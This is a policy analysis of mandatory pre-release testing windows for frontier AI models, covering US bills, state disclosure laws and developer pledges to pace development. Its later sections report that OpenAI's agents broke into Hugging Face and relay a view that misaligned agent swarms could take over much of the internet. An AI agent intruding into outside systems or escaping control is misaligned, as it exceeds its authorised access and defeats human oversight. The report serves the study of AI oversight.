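The penalty for skipping the window is at least $100,000 a day. In the earlier example of two developers, the one that cut its testing gained 3, or $30 million, so the minimum fine would take 300 days to cancel the gain. A real developer with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day. The bill sets only a minimum, so a court could impose a higher fine, but neither a developer nor its rivals could count on that in advance.

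The bill's rule on correcting a violation could cost a developer more than the fine. Before starting a case, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day. The first submits its model and releases it on day 21. The second releases immediately, gets a notice on day 14, withdraws on day 21 and probably has to wait another 21 days before returning to the market. Each has had the market to itself for three weeks, but the second has also cut off its customers' service. If the notice comes only after two months, the second developer keeps most of its advantage. Nothing in this procedure stops a developer from refusing to withdraw and paying $100,000 a day instead, unless a court makes that expensive.

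A compulsory window also needs a rule for models that change during testing. The July bill requires access to the model that the developer will release, but does not specify what happens if the developer trains it further on day 15. Restarting the window after every change would punish a company for repairing a fault that the NSA had just found. If the window never restarts, the NSA could spend three weeks testing a version that customers will not get. A sensible rule would require only a short retest after repairs to safeguards, but a full new window after any training that might add abilities. Longer windows make the problem worse, because a model is more likely to change over 45 days than over 21.

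### Rival efforts in Congress

The Senate talks that seemed most likely to produce a law were about questions other than a testing window. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. No text was public at that point. The main dispute was over who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

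A power to block can protect testing time even without a fixed window, if officials may use it because tests are unfinished. The negotiators had not published the wording that would determine whether officials could do so here. A judge would probably more readily uphold a block based on a dangerous result than one based on a request for another two weeks. Nearly three weeks before the talks stalled, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were divided over how far the law should go.

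In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wanted a civilian agency to run federal testing, have worked on two texts. They released one of them, a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in the week that Trump signed his order. It would write CAISI into law, and its definition of acceptable risk mitigation refers to a model's anticipated benefits. That standard concerns outcomes, so a developer might claim to meet it after one week of testing or after ten. The draft would also override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group as saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

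Their July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has become the one safety advocates compare weaker bills to. It defines a company's "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. That suggests the bill's coverage depends at least partly on spending, and the wording would stop a company from getting under a threshold by changing its bookkeeping.

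Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have written an outline, but neither is a bill. A testing period in either one would still need the details that caused problems in Warner's July text, including when the period begins, which version the testers get and what the penalty is for a violation.

The idea of compulsory federal evaluation predates the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced exactly a year before Cruz's objection, would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress has had proposals to put testing under the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA. The choice affects testing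 time, because an agency that already has experts and secure computers can start on the first day, while a new board would have to recruit. The July bill gave its board 120 days to hold a first meeting and agree on bylaws.

### What developers have proposed

Several leading developers have also called for compulsory testing. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require independent tests and let the government block a release. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only if the company had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than $1 billion on research. A start-up below both financial thresholds could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and remain exempt.

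In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company said the draft represented its June proposals. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

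The 72-hour period would speed up a warning, but it begins only when the evaluators have finished. Periodic reviews also need not coincide with releases. If evaluators visit every six months and a developer releases a model every two or three months, some models will reach customers before anyone outside the company has examined them closely. Evaluators who had run out of time would find the standard for blocking a release hardest to meet, because they would have to show an imminent danger with only an unfinished test.

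Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He has a point, since in June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market without having to show that 50 people were in imminent danger. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after some safety advocates said they were "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

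In June, OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation that could not block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a framework that appears to be OpenAI's, adds a deadline to that proposal. If CAISI has not finished by then, the requirement lapses and the developer can release the model. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a review of up to 30 days by a standards body.

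Like the executive order, these proposals set maximum testing windows, but a maximum can protect testers much better when the evaluation is compulsory. The developer then has to wait until the evaluator finishes or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. The table below shows the wait before release for models that need different amounts of testing, assuming a 30-day deadline.

| Rule | Testers need 10 days | Testers need 25 days | Testers need 60 days |
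|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, at most 30 days | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Compulsory evaluation that lapses after 30 days | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Compulsory access for at least 45 days | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Release only once testers have finished | 10 | 25 | 60 |

For most models, the rule that lapses after 30 days works as well as a full clearance requirement and wastes less time than Warner's 45 days. It fails for models that need 60 days of testing, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. Warner's rule gives testers 15 more days with those models, but it also imposes a long wait on every minor update. A law could combine the two by requiring an evaluation period that lapses after 30 days unless the testers find something serious, which would give them another 30.

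A deadline also gives a developer a reason to answer questions slowly. If testers spend eight of their 30 days waiting for a working connection or a missing document, they have 22 left. A law could pause the testing period while testers wait for something the developer has to provide. It would also have to let the testers decide when their evaluation is complete. Otherwise, a developer could hand over the model, count one automated test as the evaluation and release the model a week later.

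### The queue

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objects that compulsory review would leave American models waiting in a queue. Whether that would happen depends on how many models are released, how long each review takes and how many reviewers there are.

The average number of models under review at any time is the number of releases per day multiplied by the length of a review in days. With 30 covered releases a year, that is about 3.7 models if each review takes 45 days (30 ÷ 365 × 45), or about 2.5 if each takes 30 days. Thirty releases a year is not a high estimate. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released six models: Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. In November they released at least three more: Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. At least nine models in three months is a pace of 36 or more a year. If each Fable and Mythos pair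 counts as one model, because the two differ mainly in their safeguards, the pace is still at least 28. Neither figure includes releases by Google, Meta, xAI or other developers.

Averages understate the need for staff, because releases cluster. Three of those nine models came out on the same day. The last column of the next table shows how many teams would be enough at least 95% of the time, assuming that releases arrive at random and each model needs its own team.

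| Length of review | Average number of models under review | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Warner's July bill) | 1.7 | 4 |
| 30 days (Hassabis's maximum) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 45 days (Warner and Schatz) | 3.7 | 7 |
| 90 days (the abandoned draft order) | 7.4 | 12 |

A team of ten working full-time on one model throughout a 45-day window would put in about 320 person-days, slightly less than a week's work by the 70 experts Microsoft assigned to GPT-5. Thirty reviews a year would take 9,600 person-days. At 220 working days per person, that would require about 44 people, or 70 if the government wanted seven full teams for busy periods. The unit that evaluates models for the EU's AI Office had 36 staff when enforcement began.

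Cutting the window to 30 days would reduce the number of staff needed only if the testers did less work. Fitting the same 320 person-days into about 21 business days would require 15 people per team instead of ten, or 75 people across five teams.

The federal government could afford a staff of this size. Seventy specialists at an assumed $500,000 each, including their computing, would cost $35 million a year, or about $1.2 million per release. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the work requires rare skills, some of it requires a security clearance, and developers can offer more money.

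Sacks' objection applies much less to proposals with a fixed window, because no model waits for another. If Warner's board had three teams and seven models arrived at once, all seven developers could still release on day 45, but the teams would test each model less thoroughly, which would harm safety.

A queue forms when developers have to wait for the testers to finish. Three teams that each take 45 days per model can complete about 24 reviews a year. If 30 models arrive each year, the backlog grows by nearly six a year, and after two years a new model would wait more than five months for its review to begin. Four teams could complete 32 reviews, which is enough on average but leaves little slack when several models arrive together. Congress could require clearance and then fail to fund the staff for it, so a deadline after which the requirement lapses is a reasonable safeguard for developers.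 But the deadline also gives an administration that dislikes testing an easy way to end it, because without staff to do the evaluations, the requirement would lapse for every model.

Even without a queue, the length of the window matters to a single company. Forty-five days is 62% of the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the window could start only after training had ended, Anthropic would have had 28 days to train and prepare the next version before handing it over for testing, unless it worked on two models at once. Developers do overlap their models, and much of their own testing could run alongside the government's. But a flat 45 days would push them towards fewer, larger releases, which might be less safe because each would be a bigger jump in ability. Shorter windows for small updates would avoid this, if the law could define a small update.

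### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In his view, large developers welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Testing rules do weigh more heavily on small firms. During a 45-day wait, a company with only one product would have nothing to sell, while a company with ten could still sell the other nine.

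Anthropic's June thresholds answer Sacks's objection fairly well, because they would bind Anthropic and exempt most start-ups. But a small company can also build or adapt a dangerous model, which the thresholds could miss. Warner's July bill would cover such a model because its criteria are based only on ability, but this means it has no exemption for start-ups. A compromise would be to exempt small companies from the testing window unless a quick government test suggested that their model was dangerous.

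Hashim makes almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic's October draft reads as if its business interests had won out over its concern for safety. He also worries that a weak federal law would close off stronger regulation later. The draft would override some state laws, and a company benefits when one lenient federal rule replaces several strict state ones, even if the federal rule is presented as a safety measure. Anthropic replied that these are "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June. The best evidence for Hashim's view is the high bar for blocking a release, which is unrelated to the cost of testing and protects the largest developers as much as any others.

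It also matters who chooses and pays the testers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that hopes for another contract could still have a reason to finish on time and find little. Warner's July bill would give the testing to the NSA, which does not need developers' money, but it would seat experts from AI companies on the board that defines dangerous abilities. These experts could not vote on matters from which their employers would "directly and materially benefit". However, a definition that covered a rival's model might benefit their employers only indirectly, so they might still be able to vote on it. Letting them advise the board without voting would be safer and would still make use of their knowledge.

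### Lost ground to China

Opponents also argue that a compulsory wait would help Chinese developers catch up. Warner responds in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can have stronger safeguards without losing the race.

The arithmetic mostly supports him if the company can keep working with its new model during the wait. Suppose an American company finishes a new model every 90 days and has to wait 45 days before each release. If its researchers can use the finished model and start on the next one during the wait, every release comes 45 days late, but the delay does not accumulate. The fourth model is 45 days late, like the first. If the company may not use the new model internally during the review, and its next model depends on that help, each wait also postpones the following model. The fourth model is then 180 days late. The White House's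 unpublished framework reportedly limits employees' access during its voluntary review, so a law that copies it could cause these accumulating delays. In a race with China, such limits are by far the most damaging part of a testing window.

Even a constant delay can cost an American company revenue that it could have spent on research, because customers who want the best model available may choose a Chinese one during the 45 days. In return, the company's customers are less likely to suffer an accident, and American banks and power companies have time to prepare. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost revenue depends on how many customers would switch in six weeks. Many American companies would hesitate to move sensitive work to a Chinese provider for so short a time.

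Warner's July bill would apply to foreign developers that enter the American market, and because it covers foreign commerce, an American developer could not avoid it by launching abroad first. Enforcement would be much harder against a Chinese company that publishes its weights online from outside the United States. Such a company is unlikely to give the NSA 21 days' notice, and the Attorney General cannot withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. The bill does not define a "provider", so an American cloud company that offered the downloaded model to customers might have to give the notice itself. That would keep some untested Chinese models out of American data centres for a few weeks, but a criminal could still run one on a home computer.

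## Laws and standards on disclosing how long a model was tested

Congress has not agreed on how long testing should take, but three states have passed laws that require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The only date the report must include is the model's release date. Under all three laws, developers don't have to publish when they tested the model, how long the tests took or which version they tested.

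### What the three laws require

California's law, usually called SB 53, was the template for the other two. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it deploys such a model. Deployment means letting third parties use the model, but access for evaluation doesn't count. METR could therefore test a model for a month before any report was due, but a limited release to 20 companies would require one.

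Smaller developers have to include little more in the report than the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A start-up below that threshold would not have to publish anything about its tests, even if its model were just as large. Developers can put this information in a system card.

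The large developers must also publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it.

New York's RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, and the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies California's list of report contents almost word for word. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

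The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the same report but with the summaries of tests in a machine-readable format. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires audits. An earlier version of California's bill required them starting in 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

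| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Start of 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who must summarize tests | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Report due | By deployment | Same | Same |
| External evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit |
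| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Dates or length of testing | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Version tested | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Illinois penalties come from the text that the General Assembly engrossed before final passage. In all three states, only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. In the two-developer example, cutting testing from four weeks to one was worth $30 million, ten times the highest of these penalties.

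### How the laws could still reach testing time

New York offers the most promising route. The state's new office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency, so it could probably ask for test dates without a new law. California's attorney general could make a weaker argument that the "extent" of an evaluator's involvement includes the number of days it had. The law doesn't define "extent", and a developer could reply that naming its evaluators and the subjects they covered is enough.

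A developer could also bind itself legally by promising a fixed testing period in its framework. If it promised external evaluators 20 business days, giving them less time would break the law. Developers have avoided such exact commitments. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". Even a very short testing window would probably not violate either wording.

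Even an exact promise would be easy to withdraw, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. It could drop a commitment to 20 days of testing, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

SB 53's ban on false statements is more useful because it makes published testing times more believable. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A developer that advertised four weeks of testing after doing one would risk a penalty. However, the ban does not require developers to publish how long they tested.

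The Illinois audits could expose some broken promises, because the auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. But an annual audit may come months after the release. And if the framework doesn't specify a testing period, the auditor has nothing to compare a five-day window with.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A September 2026 dispute over SB 53 shows that a specific framework can expose a company to accusations of breaking the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, committing to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6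 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It said the newer framework explains how those practices fit specific legal requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law also requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks.

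Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies may choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, at $1 million each. The accusation may matter more to the lawyers who write the next framework. OpenAI was accused because it promised something an outsider could check, and a company that promised to assess risks "as appropriate" would have been much safer from such an accusation. An outsider could check a minimum number of testing days just as easily, so developers are unlikely to volunteer one under this law unless their rivals do too.

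### Voluntary reporting standards

SB 53 encourages developers to go beyond the required disclosures and follow industry best practice. It doesn't define best practice, which leaves room for voluntary standards.

The most detailed standard for reporting test results is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because many reports give too little information for others to judge whether a test was any good. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of reporting that its creators consider exemplary. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade reports.

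STREAM's first version applies only to tests of chemical and biological abilities. A developer could meet every criterion without disclosing how long anyone spent testing for cyberattack or deception abilities. To protect testing time, a standard has to cover the whole period before release, including the tests that no one managed to run.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Those reports came out before STREAM existed, so any gaps in them are a baseline, not evidence that developers ignored the standard. The comparison covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. The closest thing to a survey of testing time is still the list miclchen compiled.

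External evaluators can publish testing times themselves, as METR does in its reports. This helps most when the evaluator and the developer count the time differently, as METR and OpenAI may have done for o3. But an evaluator can report only on its own work, and the developer's internal teams do most of the testing.

### What a useful entry contains

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has one of the better entries on external testing, because a single sentence gives the tester, the subject and the dates. According to miclchen, it reports that SecureBio ran its biology tests on two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. The sentence leaves out how many people took part, how the checkpoints differed from the released model, and what SecureBio would have done with another week.

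Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment, and why, but doesn't state how long Apollo had access. The lack of an assessment probably matters more than the length of access to someone deciding whether to trust the model, but a good entry would disclose both.

The example below combines them. The evaluator and the model are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
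|---|---|
| Evaluator and subject | Evaluator A, help with cyberattacks |
| Unfinished version | Checkpoint 7, from 5 to 23 April 2027 |
| Final version | From 26 to 28 April |
| Time lost | Two business days in the first week, because the connection failed |
| Effort | Four testers, 410 hours in total |
| Access | Answers and reasoning without safety filters, no fine-tuning |
| Findings sent to developer | 30 April |
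| Changes after testing | Safeguards repaired on 4 May, not retested by A |
| Unfinished work | No time to build a test for attacks on power grids |
| Release | 11 May 2027 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that Evaluator A had its first access 26 business days before release. But A had a working model for 16 business days, and had the final version for only three of them. The developer had six full business days between receiving the findings and releasing the model.

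Evaluator A should confirm the entry before publication, because hours are the easiest item to exaggerate and the developer has no good way of knowing them. It should also confirm the line on unfinished work, since a developer would be tempted to soften it.

Internal testing needs a different entry because it starts during training and has no clear first day. It would be more useful to report the time between the last change to the model's weights and its release, and to list the tests that staff repeated on that final version. If a company changed the weights on Thursday and released the model on Monday, readers could see that it had about four days to test the final version and judge how thorough the testing was.

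Disclosing the testing dates would take a developer little effort, since it already knows them and the entry would fit on half a page. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets or security, but a list of dates would rarely qualify. A rival might learn roughly when training had finished, but that would be of little use once the model is on sale.

### Who could use the information

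Large customers have the most direct use for disclosed testing times. A bank could require 20 business days of external testing in its contracts, which would turn disclosure into a private minimum. In the two-developer example, buyers had to withhold more than $30 million from a developer before it preferred to test for four weeks, so a few cautious customers would not be enough, though a government that bought AI for all its departments might be.

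Insurers could charge more for a hastily tested model, though the effect may be modest. Suppose an accident would cost the insurer $1 billion, and cutting testing from four weeks to one raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. The fair premium rises by $10 million, a third of what the developer gained by cutting. The premium would change the developer's decision only if the chance of an accident rose by more than three percentage points. Insurers would also need years of published testing times and accident records to estimate how much shorter testing raises the risk.

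A very short test might make investors worry about a recall or an export-control order like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. But investors also profit from an early release, so some would see a four-day test as good news.

People harmed in an accident could use published testing dates in court. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave existing legal remedies in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence and argue that a developer had tested for one week when its competitors took four. The RAISE Act gives the public no new right to sue over violations of the act. Without published dates, the victim's lawyers would have to persuade a judge to order the developer to hand the dates over.

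Rivals could use the testing dates in a system card to check whether a developer kept a promise about testing, but the card comes out on the day of release, when a developer that broke the promise has already gained its lead.

Regulators and researchers may gain the most from disclosure in the long run. The proposals for 20 business days, 30 days and 45 days are not backed by any experiment showing how much testers find in each week. If developers published testing times for every model, researchers could compare those times with the faults users discover after release. The comparison would be rough, since riskier models tend to get longer tests, but it would be better evidence than there is now.

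### How disclosure can backfire

Once a longer reported testing time brings developers praise or customers, they will try to lengthen it with as little effort as possible. They can send an evaluator an early checkpoint and count every day until release, including weekends, outages and the days after the evaluator has finished. In the fictional entry, this method gives 36 calendar days, from 5 April to 11 May, for 16 business days of usable access. A law that required developers to disclose only the length of testing would mostly encourage them to start counting sooner. It would also have to require them to disclose which version was tested, how many days were usable and what work was left unfinished.

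Comparisons of testing time can also be unfair when an update is small. Five days may be plenty for a model that differs from its predecessor only in speed. Readers need to know what changed, or they will fault a developer for sensibly testing less.

A more serious danger is that publishing short testing windows makes them look normal. The median of the 13 windows on public record is five business days, so a developer that gives evaluators six can claim to be better than average. A defendant in a negligence case could cite that median as evidence of ordinary industry practice, and a developer could make the same argument to the EU's AI Office. A disclosure rule therefore works better alongside a reference figure, such as the Code's 20 business days. A developer could then state how far its window fell short of that figure and why, instead of comparing itself with others whose windows were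 also short.

Voluntary disclosure also embarrasses the companies that disclose the most. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly every short testing window on the public list because they published the details or let their evaluators do so. Google's "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro might mean two or eight, so nobody can accuse the company of testing too briefly. A compulsory rule would remove the advantage of being vague.

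These problems are good reasons to write the disclosure rule carefully, but they don't make secrecy better, because testing periods were already short when few people knew about them.

### What developers and Carnegie want

Some of the largest developers support mandatory disclosure in general. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a system card at release that summarizes the developer's tests, their results and any safeguards its safety framework requires. The card would not have to state how long testing lasted. A company would also have 30 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, so it could omit a required item on release day, when most people read the card, and add it a month later.

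Both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, including its audit requirement, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Trade groups criticized the bill over liability, unclear auditing standards and its effects on open-source work. Supporting the bill was relatively easy for the two companies because they already published system cards and invited outside tests. Their support also doesn't mean they want permanent state rules, since Anthropic's draft federal bill in October would have overridden some state laws.

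The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument applies well to testing time. Automation may make 20 days excessive for some tests, and new dangers may make it far too short for others, but a requirement to publish testing dates would not need rewriting in either case.

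On 10 November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. The guide describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

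Singer and colleagues also count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages risk. It may be the most important of those choices for testing time. If officials accept "as appropriate" as an adequate description of external testing, they will have nothing to verify. They could instead press each large developer to state how many days evaluators normally get, which version they test, and who may approve less time. SB 53 would then require the developer to follow that policy or publish a reason for changing it.

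## Pledges among developers not to undercut one another

A developer that promises its evaluators 20 business days for testing in its published framework binds only itself. Rivals can keep their wording vague, test for a week and release first. Some developers have therefore made promises that depend on what their rivals do, and in 2026 several chief executives began to discuss slowing down together. None of the resulting pledges specifies how long testing should last.

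### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

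If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious developer that came close to building AGI first, that developer would have one fewer rival and could test its models for longer. But OpenAI decides whether a developer meets those conditions. By autumn 2026 there was a reasonable case that Anthropic met both, and OpenAI was still releasing models to compete with it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

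The last condition limits the damage, but it still ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer of dangerous models. If testing time worked the same way and a rival tested for five days, OpenAI could cut its own testing from 20 days to six without breaking its commitment. The clause is about safeguards, so a rival with similar safeguards that spent less time testing them might not trigger it.

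Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to hold a model back until the required safeguards were ready, although a footnote let it lower those safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The February version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. If every company made the same promise, each could believe in a close race that it was second and so had no duty to delay.

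The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | Condition | What the developer promises or may do | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help the rival | Restrains it |
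| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Permits partial matching |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Delay development | Restrains the leader only |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt some measures itself | Permits matching |

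Letting a developer match a careless rival can sometimes help safety, because a mutual promise holds only if each developer expects the others to respond to a breach, as in the earlier example of two developers. But the threat of a response works only if the rival knows what would trigger it, and these clauses let the company that wants to be released from its own rules decide that privately.

### The July statement and Amodei's first essay

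In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few details but pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Fudan University describes a similar proposal for a joint pause in several countries. The reasoning is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

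The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." By 30 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

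The statement's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the means to slow down later, but did not commit themselves or their employers to anything.

Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. That objection is unfair when applied to a full halt, since a company that halted alone would mostly lose its place to others. It is stronger when applied to testing time, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have given outside evaluators another week with each model and lost much less ground, but they generally hadn't.

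Anthropic then slowed down temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". On 11 September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

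The next day Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

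By "pacing", Amodei meant "ensuring companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm it. He did not propose to halt training. His description is close to a definition of protected testing time, although he did not say how much time would be adequate. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

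Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, for which Amodei wants government help and an antitrust waiver. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. One of Amodei's arguments for it was that Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

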